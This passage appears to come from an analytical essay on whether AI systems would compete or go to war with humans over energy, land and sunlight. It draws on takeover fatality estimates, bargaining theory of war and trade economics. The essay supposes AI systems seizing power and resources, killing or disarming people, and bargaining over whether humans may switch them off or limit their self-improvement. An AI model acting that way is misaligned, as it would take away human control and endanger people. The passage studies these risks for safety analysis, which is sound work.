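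This demand has grown despite gains in efficiency. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But over the same period people started using AI for video, long chains of reasoning and tasks it carries out by itself, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. Data centres' total energy use rose by 17% in 2025.

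Data-centre companies are waiting for grid connections, gas turbines and a type of fast memory chip that the IEA expects to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. These shortages have little to do with the amount of energy in nature. Some American developers are building gas plants on site to avoid the wait for the grid. The IEA calculates that these sites need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, because a data centre's load swings sharply and the site must never lose power.

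Residents in many places object to new data centres, partly because they fear higher electricity bills. The fear is reasonable where supply is tight, since a large new customer can force a utility to build power stations and lines. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large new customer can lower bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Regulators can decide who pays for new lines.

These are disputes between people. Companies and households want the same electricity, and governments settle most of the disputes through prices, permits and queues. The IEA also notes that data centres have been targets in conflict zones, but it attributes this to their importance as infrastructure and does not describe anyone fighting over their electricity supply. Present demand therefore shows that AI uses a scarce resource, as premise 2 requires, but not that AI systems compete with humans to get it for themselves.

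Abundant sunlight in space does not help a town that is waiting for a transformer, so it matters which kind of scarcity an argument is about. If machines had 100 GW and could not leave Earth, humanity's 20 TW would be 200 times their own supply and a large gain. If they had the Sun's whole output, 20 TW would add about one part in 20 trillion. The machines would therefore have the strongest incentive to take what humans have early on, when they were also weakest.

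### The objection that space is large enough

Some people who favour rapid AI development reply that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has so many resources. They usually imagine it building a Dyson swarm, a fleet of solar collectors around the Sun that captures much or all of the Sun's light. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), a paper about prolonging life on Earth by removing gas from the Sun, estimates that building such a swarm from the planet Mercury could take only decades. It also warns that a large swarm may be impossible to maintain for long, because the collectors would need constant steering to prevent one collision from setting off others.

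Material for solar collectors is plentiful. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) calculates that Jupiter's mass, if all of it were usable, would make a shell 10 metres thick around the Sun at Earth's distance. A shell one millimetre thick would need a ten-thousandth of that mass.

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but it contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. A species that wanted rock and metal close to the Sun would therefore give up a good deal by leaving Earth whole, at least until it could mine the outer planets and their moons.

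Yudkowsky answers the objection by estimating how much sunlight a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the sky, so leaving a hole for Earth in a swarm of solar collectors would lose that share of the sunlight. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but this does not mean he will give it to anyone who asks. Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could trade their labor for the sunlight, since the machines might make better use of it themselves.

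The price is higher if the hole cannot move. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so a hole fixed in place would light it for only minutes a year. To provide light all year, builders would have to leave a gap along the whole of Earth's orbit:

| Opening in the swarm | Formula | Share of the Sun's output | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hole the size of Earth | r² / 4d² | 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | $77 |
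| Gap along Earth's whole orbit | r / d | 4.3 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | about $7 million |

Here r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. The gap lets through more than 90,000 times as much sunlight as the hole.

Both formulas treat the Sun as a point, but it is about 109 times as wide as Earth. A swarm at Mercury's distance would therefore need a gap of about 0.7% of its area for people to see the whole Sun all year. Builders who wanted to spare Earth could lose much less sunlight than that. They could turn collectors edge-on as they passed in front of Earth, use other collectors further out to catch the light that missed Earth, or use mirrors to send Earth its usual share. The swarm would need constant steering anyway. The sunlight given up could therefore be close to Yudkowsky's figure, but only if the builders made some effort to limit the loss.

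A laboratory experiment shows how one user of energy can deprive another of it without having any purpose. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, connected two vials of silver particles in parallel to the same limited supply of electricity. Under a strong enough voltage, the particles can line up into a chain that conducts current, but usually a chain formed in only one vial. That chain drew so much current that the voltage across both vials fell too low for a chain to form in the other.

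Han and colleagues extend the idea to a structure around the Sun, which would similarly cut off life on Earth from its source of energy. The physics of the comparison holds, because whoever collects sunlight nearer the Sun leaves less for those further out. But unlike silver particles, the builders of such a structure could choose to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The researchers also acknowledge that the general law they want to support, under which nature selects the paths that use up energy fastest, is disputed.

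### A month's delay

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks rapid industrial growth on Earth is a more likely threat to humans than a swarm that blocks the Sun. Machines that expanded as fast as possible might overheat or poison the planet. To keep it habitable for people, they would have to build more slowly at first or move their industry into space sooner. Christiano guesses that this would delay them by closer to a month than a year.

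Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. He thinks sparing humans would probably delay the machines by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For a patient species, the main loss from waiting is that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. This happens over billions of years, and a month is less than a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would deprive the machines of well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have.

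What would happen to humans depends on the share of resources the machines set aside for them. Preserving Earth with its oceans and forests would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth. Keeping people in shelters while industry ruined the planet around them would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take the least, which Greenblatt thinks might be a trillionth. Many people would not regard this as survival, and he counts it as death for anyone who would object to it.

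Sparing humans would take such a small share of resources that very slight concern for them could be enough to save them. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that societies spend far more than this on protecting the environment and on other causes most people care little about. Arnault would presumably pay $77 to keep 8 billion people alive. Yudkowsky would not deny this, since he says his comparison concerns only goals that don't interest the owner of the fortune.

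Greenblatt's notes list three situations in which slight concern would not be enough:

- **Impatience.** A machine that cares mainly about the near future might count a month's delay as a serious loss. Greenblatt adds that such a machine would have less reason to take over in the first place and more reason to accept a deal.
- **Races between AIs.** If several AIs are expanding at once, whichever slows down to protect humans falls behind. At one doubling a year, a month's delay leaves it about 6% smaller than its rivals, and at one doubling a month it ends up half their size.
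- **Failure to act.** A machine might care slightly about humans and never get round to doing anything about it, as people and organisations often neglect cheap things that matter little to them.

Christiano considers the second of these the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days can matter a great deal to a machine that is fighting another, even though they hardly matter to the machines as a whole. Humans would then die because of a conflict between machines over resources.

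### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimates that if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, about half of all living people would die, averaged over the possible outcomes, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls the subject very speculative.

Most of the risk of extinction comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, and a 20% chance that one of the exceptions would make slight concern useless. The chance that slight concern exists and is enough is therefore about 70% (0.85 × 0.8). After allowing for AIs that care much more, or that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates a chance of about 25% that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

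The other deaths have little to do with scarcity. AIs might kill people to make a takeover succeed or to keep power afterwards, especially if they were not far ahead of humans. If expansion did not wipe people out, Greenblatt expects that these killings would claim about a quarter of them on average. He also gives an 8% chance that AIs would want to kill many people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them. Slight concern for people would do little to prevent either kind of death, because the AIs would have a stronger reason to cause them.

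This calculation depends heavily on the 85% figure. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%. Most of that came from the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive so it could trade with aliens who cared about humans. The reader put the chance that training would produce the right kind of concern at only about 1%.

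### Soares on indifference and slight concern

Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to choose between the Sun and the living things on Earth. However much sunlight it already had, it would also gather the energy in plants and animals whenever doing so yielded more than it used. This reasoning underlies the theorems he proved with Benson-Tilsen, and it does not depend on the size of the solar system.

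He also argues that humans could be dangerous to a superintelligence. Having built one, they could build a second, and the first might find it easier to remove them than to guard against a rival. Christiano replies that guarding against humans would also take few resources for a civilisation far ahead of them, less than a trillionth of what it had.

Soares argues that an AI's slight concern for humans might not save them, because there are very many ways to care about weaker beings and most of them would not keep humans alive and well. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. It might prefer to spend the same resources on creatures that resembled humans but suited it better. He thinks getting an AI to care a little in the right way is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in general.

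Christiano finds this too confident. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and he estimates that they would give more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. If people tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, most people would try something else. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their developers train them to treat people well. Soares partly conceded during the exchange, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself.

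Humans are only one species, and their record of sparing others is mixed. Soares cites horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Those that remain are alive largely because some people like them, but that fondness did not keep horses as numerous as they were when they were useful. Slight concern for a species may be better at preventing its extinction than at preventing a great many deaths.

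More precise figures for energy and matter would not settle this disagreement, because the two men disagree about what goals a trained machine would have. If sparing humans took a millionth of the machines' resources instead of a billionth, machines as generous as Christiano estimates humans to be would still give up that much. If it took only a trillionth, an AI with no concern for humans would still not spare them.

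### Levin on resistance

In 2026 Levin, another writer on AI risk, objected that Greenblatt's estimates assign too much probability to outcomes in which about half of humanity dies. Levin argued that people who saw the oceans beginning to boil would fight as hard as they could, and that either they would win early or the AI would decide to exterminate them. Levin therefore thinks it unlikely that an AI would kill billions of people as a side effect and then tolerate the survivors.

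Levin adds that societies tend to withstand an attack until their defences fail, then collapse quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians until it is beaten. He also compares extinction with air crashes. Most crashes kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This comparison is weaker because passengers all suffer the same impact, while people are spread across the planet.

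Across all futures, including those without an AI takeover, Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases where only a tiny number survive, as if in a zoo. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh costs as calmly as Greenblatt assumes, since current AI systems often seem confused or erratic when they defy people.

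Sparing humans would be harder if they resisted. The estimate of a month's delay includes keeping the planet habitable, but not defending the machines' industry against billions of people trying to destroy it. A species far more capable than humans could probably disarm them with little effort and without killing many. One that was only somewhat more capable might find it easier to kill them, even if it had wanted nothing from them except room to build.

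## When rivals for a resource fight instead of dividing it

Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose Upper and Lower, the two villages that share a well, go to war and damage the shaft, so that it yields 80 buckets a day instead of 100. Whoever wins, the villages would have had 20 more buckets a day between them if they had agreed to the same outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. Both sides know beforehand that fighting is wasteful, so when they fight, something must have stopped them from making a deal.

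The puzzle is the main difficulty for premise 3, the claim that competition between humans and a more capable species would turn into conflict. Scarcity gives each side a reason both to want more of a resource and to avoid wasting any. Anyone who defends the premise has to show what would prevent a settlement.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon treats war as a lottery that imposes losses on both sides. In the version in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), one side, here Lower, wins with probability p. War destroys a share d of the resource whoever wins, and the winner takes all that remains. Lower can therefore expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and Upper can expect (1 − p)(1 − d).

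If neither village likes gambling for its own sake, each will accept any share at least as large as what it expects from war. Both will therefore accept a deal that gives Lower a share x, as long as:

p(1 − d) ≤ x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

These shares make up the bargaining range. Its width is always d, the share that war would have destroyed.

Suppose Lower has a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the water. Lower can expect 24 buckets from war (0.3 × 80), and Upper can expect 56 (0.7 × 80). Any deal that gives Lower between 24 and 44 buckets is at least as good for both villages as fighting. If Lower were weaker, it would have to settle for less, but the range would be just as wide.

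If Lower now gets only 10 buckets, it has a reason to fight. Powell points out that when both sides know the odds, Upper should concede as much as it takes to avoid war. Upper can raise Lower's share to 24 buckets and still keep 76, 20 more than it can expect from war. Lower does no better than if it had fought, so a peaceful deal can still be a poor one for the weaker side.

Fearon asks why two sides would still fight if both took all the losses from war into account. His possible answers are hidden information, unenforceable promises, and indivisible goods. He sets aside leaders who misjudge the losses or leave other people to bear them, though he considers such leaders important.

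### Hidden strength

The bargaining range disappears if both sides are confident enough of winning. If each village thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 buckets from war, and no division of 100 buckets gives 56 to both.

The villages could correct this mistake by comparing what they know, but each can gain by misleading the other. A village that looks strong gets more water, so a weak village has a reason to boast, and an honest warning from a strong village sounds just like a boast. A village may also want to hide an advantage that works only as a surprise.

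Fearon cites the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew how much their army had improved and had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

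A side that knows it may be wrong about its rival's strength can still have good reason to risk war. Suppose Upper thinks there is a 70% chance that Lower is weak and would have a 20% chance of winning, and a 30% chance that Lower is strong and would have a 60% chance. War again destroys a fifth of the water. A weak Lower would settle for 16 buckets, but a strong one would fight if offered fewer than 48.

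| Upper's offer | If Lower is weak | If Lower is strong | Upper's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 buckets | Upper keeps 52 | Upper keeps 52 | 52 |
| 16 buckets | Upper keeps 84 | War, from which Upper expects 32 | 68.4 |

The low offer is better for Upper on average, even though it brings a 30% risk of war.

A mediator can remove this risk when each side is unsure only about how much the other minds the damage from fighting, according to *Causes of War*, a survey of the theory (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024). The mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength, and both sides will accept. But if strength is hidden, no procedure can guarantee peace, even when treaties are binding. A strong side accepts only a large share, and a weak side would claim the same share if it were safe to do so. Large demands must therefore carry some risk of war to deter weak sides from making them.

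Hidden strength explains long wars less well, because fighting soon shows how strong each side is. Powell notes that 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Sometimes a side becomes more willing to fight as it learns more about its rival. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted, and went to war once it concluded he wanted more than it would ever give.

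### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some goods, such as the throne of Spain, seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because one side can usually pay the other or the two can draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war. If the villages could not divide the well, they could draw lots for it with the same odds as a war. Lower's 30% chance would then be worth 30 buckets instead of 24, and Upper's 70% chance would be worth 70 instead of 56. But the loser could ignore the result and attack anyway.

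This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would be better than war fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it. Such problems are most serious when one side is growing stronger. Suppose two sides divide a resource worth 1 in each of two rounds. The declining side would win a war with probability p<sub>1</sub> in the first round and p<sub>2</sub> in the second. If it fights in the first round and wins, it takes the resource in both rounds, but war destroys a share d of it each time. It can expect 2p<sub>1</sub>(1 − d) from fighting then.

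If it waits, it can get at most the whole resource in the first round. In the second round the other side is stronger and can dictate terms, so it offers only what the declining side could expect from fighting then, which is p<sub>2</sub>(1 − d). The declining side therefore fights in the first round if:

2p<sub>1</sub>(1 − d) > 1 + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − d)

The table shows some cases in which war destroys a tenth of the resource:

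| Chance of winning now | Chance of winning later | Expected from war now | Most it can get by waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 1.09 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.62 | 1.54 | War |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.62 | 1.72 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.09 | Peace |

In the first case, both sides would gain if the declining side got 1.7 of the total of 2 without a war. The rising side would keep 0.3, compared with the 0.18 it can expect from fighting. But the rising side can hand over only 1 in the first round, so it would have to promise the other 0.7 for the second. By then the declining side could no longer force it to give up more than 0.09.

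A preventive war can begin this way, when a side attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, whether or not it expects to be attacked. This can happen even when it knows its rival's intentions perfectly, because the rival will have both the power and a reason to ask for more.

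A longer future makes preventive war more attractive. In the last row of the table, waiting is better only because the first round is half of everything at stake. In Powell's version with endless rounds and patient sides, the first round hardly matters. Then, if war would destroy a tenth of the resource, the declining side fights whenever it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 11 percentage points. Humans who expected a more capable species to stay ahead of them forever would be in this position.

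The advantage of striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Suppose that attacking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by f and lowers the victim's equally, and that war destroys a fraction d of the resource. When 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, no division can make both sides prefer peace to attacking first. If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, this happens once f exceeds 12.5 percentage points. Baliga and Sjöström call the result a Hobbesian trap. A few people who would always attack can frighten peaceful people into attacking first, and their fear then spreads to others.

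Peace can also fail because guarding against an attack takes too many resources. If the two villages devote the equivalent of 24 buckets a day to guards but would lose only 20 a day to a war, at least one of them may prefer to fight so that it no longer needs guards. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Soares's argument that a superintelligence might remove humans to avoid having to guard against them has the same form, and it fails if guarding takes as few resources as Christiano expects.

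### Resources that make their owner stronger

A resource is especially hard to divide if having more of it makes its owner more powerful. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a credible promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wished to avoid. Giving an enemy what it demands can make it a bigger threat, a problem that Baliga and Sjöström call Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders.

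Fearon later found that such concessions need not lead to war if they shift power smoothly. In Powell's account of this result, the rising side can make a series of demands, each just small enough that the other side would rather give way than fight. War comes when a single concession causes a sudden jump in strength, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that when both sides are patient and the side giving ground sets the terms, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to cause war, where d is the share of the resource that war would destroy. If that share is a tenth, the minimum jump is about 11 percentage points.

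Electricity and computing power are resources of this kind for AI systems, which could use them to earn money, plan and build better AI. But they come in small amounts, one data centre at a time. Fearon's result suggests that AI systems could displace humans without a war. Humans might find no single loss worth fighting over and give up a little more each time, until they had little left. War would be more likely over something that made AI systems much stronger all at once.

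### Goldstein on humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason about what others will do, and are about as powerful as humans. Goldstein points out that most wars are civil wars, and that AI systems within a country could act together as a rebel group does, without a state of their own. He concludes that the usual reasons for peace would be weaker between humans and AI than between humans.

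He argues first that both sides would find it hard to estimate who would win. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, biological weapons might not affect machines, and engineers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals.

Goldstein accepts that this uncertainty would not cause a war if both sides were equally unsure. But humans and AI systems might weigh the same evidence differently, and people who regard AI as a docile tool might be certain they would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, such people would insist on at least 80% of it. An AI system that thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning would then rather fight than accept the remaining 20%.

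His second argument concerns shifts in power. AI systems improve as companies train them with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. Humans would then be losing power relative to AI systems and would have a reason to start a preventive war while they were still ahead. AI systems that expected this might attack first. Two obvious subjects for a bargain are whether humans may switch an AI system off and whether it may improve itself, but a deal on either would itself shift power. Goldstein sees no easy compromise on either, because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the AI system somewhat stronger.

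This argument is hard to answer because it doesn't assume that anyone is mistaken. But if humans still had a 90% chance of winning, they would probably have less destructive options than war, such as shutting down a data centre or declining to train the next model. It would be hard to get rival companies and governments to do the same.

Goldstein's third argument is about how far a war would spread once it began. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained that enemies often limit a war at focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a border, or the difference between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore a side's best choice only if it expects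 the other to hold back too.

AI systems might have no civilians, cities or borders, so humans would have few targets they could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own cities. Some data centres are in human cities, so it would be hard to attack the machines without killing people. But power stations and data centres are physical places that both sides could agree not to attack. AI systems trained on human writing would also have learned which limits people expect in a war. Goldstein is right that the old limits would not fit exactly, but the two sides might find others.

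Goldstein proposes several remedies:

- **Better information.** Developers could test abilities that matter in war, study how AI systems reach decisions, and run war games that involve them.
- **Slower shifts in power.** Governments could cap increases in capability and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.
- **New focal points.** Humans could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica. They could also publish a price list that matches each human city with a computing cluster, an idea adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard.
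- **A larger stake in peace.** AI systems could have property rights, which would let them trade with people, and take part in democratic politics.

Some of these measures work against each other. A territory and a government would help AI systems act together, but Goldstein also suggests giving them varied designs to make coordination harder. A cap on capability deals most directly with preventive war, and humans could impose it before any AI system was strong enough to bargain with. But it would have to hold everywhere, and companies would have a strong incentive to break it.

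The model cannot predict whether a particular war will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a given war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. Uncertainty about each other's strength and shifts in power could make war between humans and AI more likely without making it the usual outcome.

### When one side is almost certain to win

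Matthew Barnett, of the AI company Mechanize, uses the same theory to argue that a settlement is more likely than war. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he writes that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than trade if they are well informed and able to negotiate. He adds that this does not depend on their values, since economic models do not generally predict war between parties that want different things. He sees no good reason to expect hidden information, broken commitments or indivisible goods to cause a war between humans and AI.

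*Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with partly misaligned AI systems, gives an example of such a settlement. An AI system that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world proposes that it won't try, that its developers won't delete it, and that they split things 80 to 20. If the developers then reveal defences that reduce its chance to 5%, the split shifts in their favour. But they might hesitate to reveal them, because an AI system that knows about a defence can look for a way around it. Japan kept its plans secret in 1904 for the same reason.

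Barnett's argument has more force when the AI system might lose. Goldstein himself says that the bargaining model does not apply to very large gaps in power, just as it does not apply to people who step on ant-hills. As the gap grows, fighting costs the stronger side less and less, and the weaker side can demand less for keeping the peace. If p is now the stronger side's chance of winning, the weaker side's share runs from (1 − p)(1 − d) to 1 − p(1 − d):

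| Stronger side's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the stronger side would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0199 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.001999 |

Suppose the weaker side needs 5% of the resource to stay alive. In the third row, the stronger side would give up at most about 2%. This counts as a peaceful deal in the model, but the weaker side could not survive on it and would do better to take its 1% chance of winning a war. No settlement would keep both sides alive and leave the stronger side better off than fighting would.

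Five per cent is a plausible figure for land. At the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would occupy about 4% of Earth's land, and they would need more than that to support themselves, because Bangladesh imports fuel and some of its food. But 2% of the Sun's output would be about 380 billion times as much energy as people use today. If machines expected to control the solar system, they could in principle use most of Earth for a time and later compensate humans generously with resources from space. Humans would have to survive until then and rely on a promise from machines that were growing stronger, so the deal would have the same commitment problem as before.

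Humans could improve their position by making a war more destructive. An AI system with a 99% chance of winning would leave them their 5% if a war would destroy more than about 4% of the resource. Humans might do this by threatening to wreck power stations and data centres. The threat would work only if they could still carry it out after a surprise attack, and it would also give the AI system a reason to disarm them first.

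The outcome therefore depends heavily on how easily the AI system could win. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point about the classic arguments for AI risk, which assume that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI system's choice would be much more complicated.

Barnett also makes an argument that does not depend on humans' ability to fight. He expects AI systems to live under laws inherited from humans and to value secure property. An AI system would not want a rule that let the strong take from the obsolete if it expected newer models to make it obsolete too.

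This would protect humans only if AI systems regarded taking from humans as a threat to their own property. People uphold property rights among themselves and still take land from animals. Barnett replies that animals cannot make contracts and do not share our laws, whereas AI systems and humans would belong to one legal order. But stronger human groups have broken treaties with weaker ones, so a shared ability to make agreements does not always protect the weaker side.

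### Promises between machines

Advanced AI systems might be able to make promises that humans cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs that each choose a program to bargain for them and let the other AI verify it. A program's demands can depend on the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. In the two-round example, if the rising side could bind itself in this way to hand over 0.7 in the second round, that would remove the reason for a preventive war.

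Reliable promises can also cause conflict. If one AI commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other to demanding 70%, neither can back down. Each may hurry to commit first, or refuse to learn what the other has promised to avoid being influenced by it. One reader of the model suggested that each side instead destroy only part of what the other takes. In the reader's example, two sides that both insist on 51% end up with 47% each, which is wasteful but much better than a war that destroys everything.

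The model deals with bargaining between AIs. Promises of this kind could help humans by ending races between AIs. For example, two rivals that each cared slightly about humans could agree to delay their expansion by a month without either falling behind.

Humans would find it harder to join such agreements. People cannot let others inspect their minds, and governments cannot reliably bind their successors. An AI system could let humans inspect its program, but Goldstein lists humans' inability to understand what they saw as one reason to expect a war. AIs that could trust one another but not humans might therefore agree to divide the Earth among themselves.

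## Whether trade would keep the peace

Trade can leave both sides with more than they had before, whereas two villages dividing a well decide only who gets the water already there. Trade also continues only while both sides survive, so a more capable species that gained enough from trading with humans would lose by destroying them, even if it did not care what happened to them.

### Hot dogs and buns

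A species that did everything better than humans could still gain by buying some goods from them. The economist David Ricardo showed why in 1817. A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than its trading partners do, even if it is worse at producing everything.

Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the example of two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Freedonia is faster at both, but its lead is larger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs.

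Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. If they trade, Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs:

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work without trade | 26 | 50 |
| What it makes if they trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs |
| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

Both countries eat as much as before and work less. Both would gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog.

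### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares trade with each country leaving the other alone, not with conquest. Yudkowsky adds that it assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, whatever that labour earns.

It also assumes that the stronger side has a fixed amount of labour. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, charges $300 to prepare Alice's tax return. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty.

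Now suppose that Alice is a program, and that the chips and electricity to run another copy of her rent for $100 an hour. A copy could prepare the return in half an hour, for $50, so Betty could charge no more than that. If the return takes Betty an hour and she needs $60 an hour to make a living, she can't live on this work, even though Alice would still hire her at a price below $50. But if chips were so scarce that running a copy cost $1,000 an hour, Betty could charge up to $500.

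Human wages would therefore depend on what the machines were short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. It could pay them in electricity or vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy, it will do the work itself, because it uses less energy than a person would. It would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

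Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and run short of chips instead. That would help people only until a growing machine population took their land or overheated the planet.

### Rent and ownership

A family that grows 100 units of food a year on a rented plot and needs 60 to live can pay at most 40 in rent. A machine operator who can produce goods worth 1,000 units on the same plot can easily offer more, and the family has to leave. Nobody threatens anyone or breaks a law. Moravec expected robot industries to price people out of the Earth in this way.

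If the family owns the plot, it can instead charge the operator hundreds of units in rent and buy its food elsewhere, as long as someone still grows it. A simple economic model shows how much ownership matters. Suppose that total output is the square root of land multiplied by workers. In a competitive market, this formula gives half the output to landowners as rent and half to workers as wages. There are 100 units of land and 100 people, and then 9,900 machine workers arrive, each as productive as a person:

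| | People only | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total rent | 50 | 500 |
| Wage of each worker | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Income of a person with an equal share of the land | 1 | 5.05 |
| Income of a person with no land | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If a person needs 0.3 to live, people without land cannot survive on their wages, even though the world is ten times as rich. People with an equal share of the land are five times as well off as before.

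Land in this model stands for anything that production requires and nobody can make more of. Without that limit, if output grew in proportion to the number of workers, wages would stay at their old level. They could even rise if machines and people were complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. Salib and Goldstein cite a 2025 review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek for the consensus that capital and labour are complements. But that evidence comes from machines that needed people to run them, so it is a weak guide to machines that could do the whole job.

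Salib and Goldstein also point out that work that machines do badly may take up a growing share of the economy. Farming and manufacturing shrank as shares of output in the twentieth century because they became so efficient. Some customers may prefer a human athlete, nurse or companion. Neither effect guarantees a job for everyone who needs one.

Ownership helps people only if the stronger side respects it. A machine operator who could seize people's land for less than it costs to rent would save money by doing so, and a higher rent makes seizure more tempting. Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who reached the Americas, to whom the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

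### What happened to working horses

American farm horses are an example of a population that lived on the value of its labour. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a study of the tractor's effects on American farming, reports that a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Between 1880 and 1920, working animals on farms ate the crops from about 22% of the country's harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines ate the crops from another 5%.

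The number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1958 it had fallen below 3.4 million, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Off the farm, cars and trucks replaced horses, whose number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The cropland that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to produce food and fibre for people. As in the example of the rented plot, the land had become worth more in another use.

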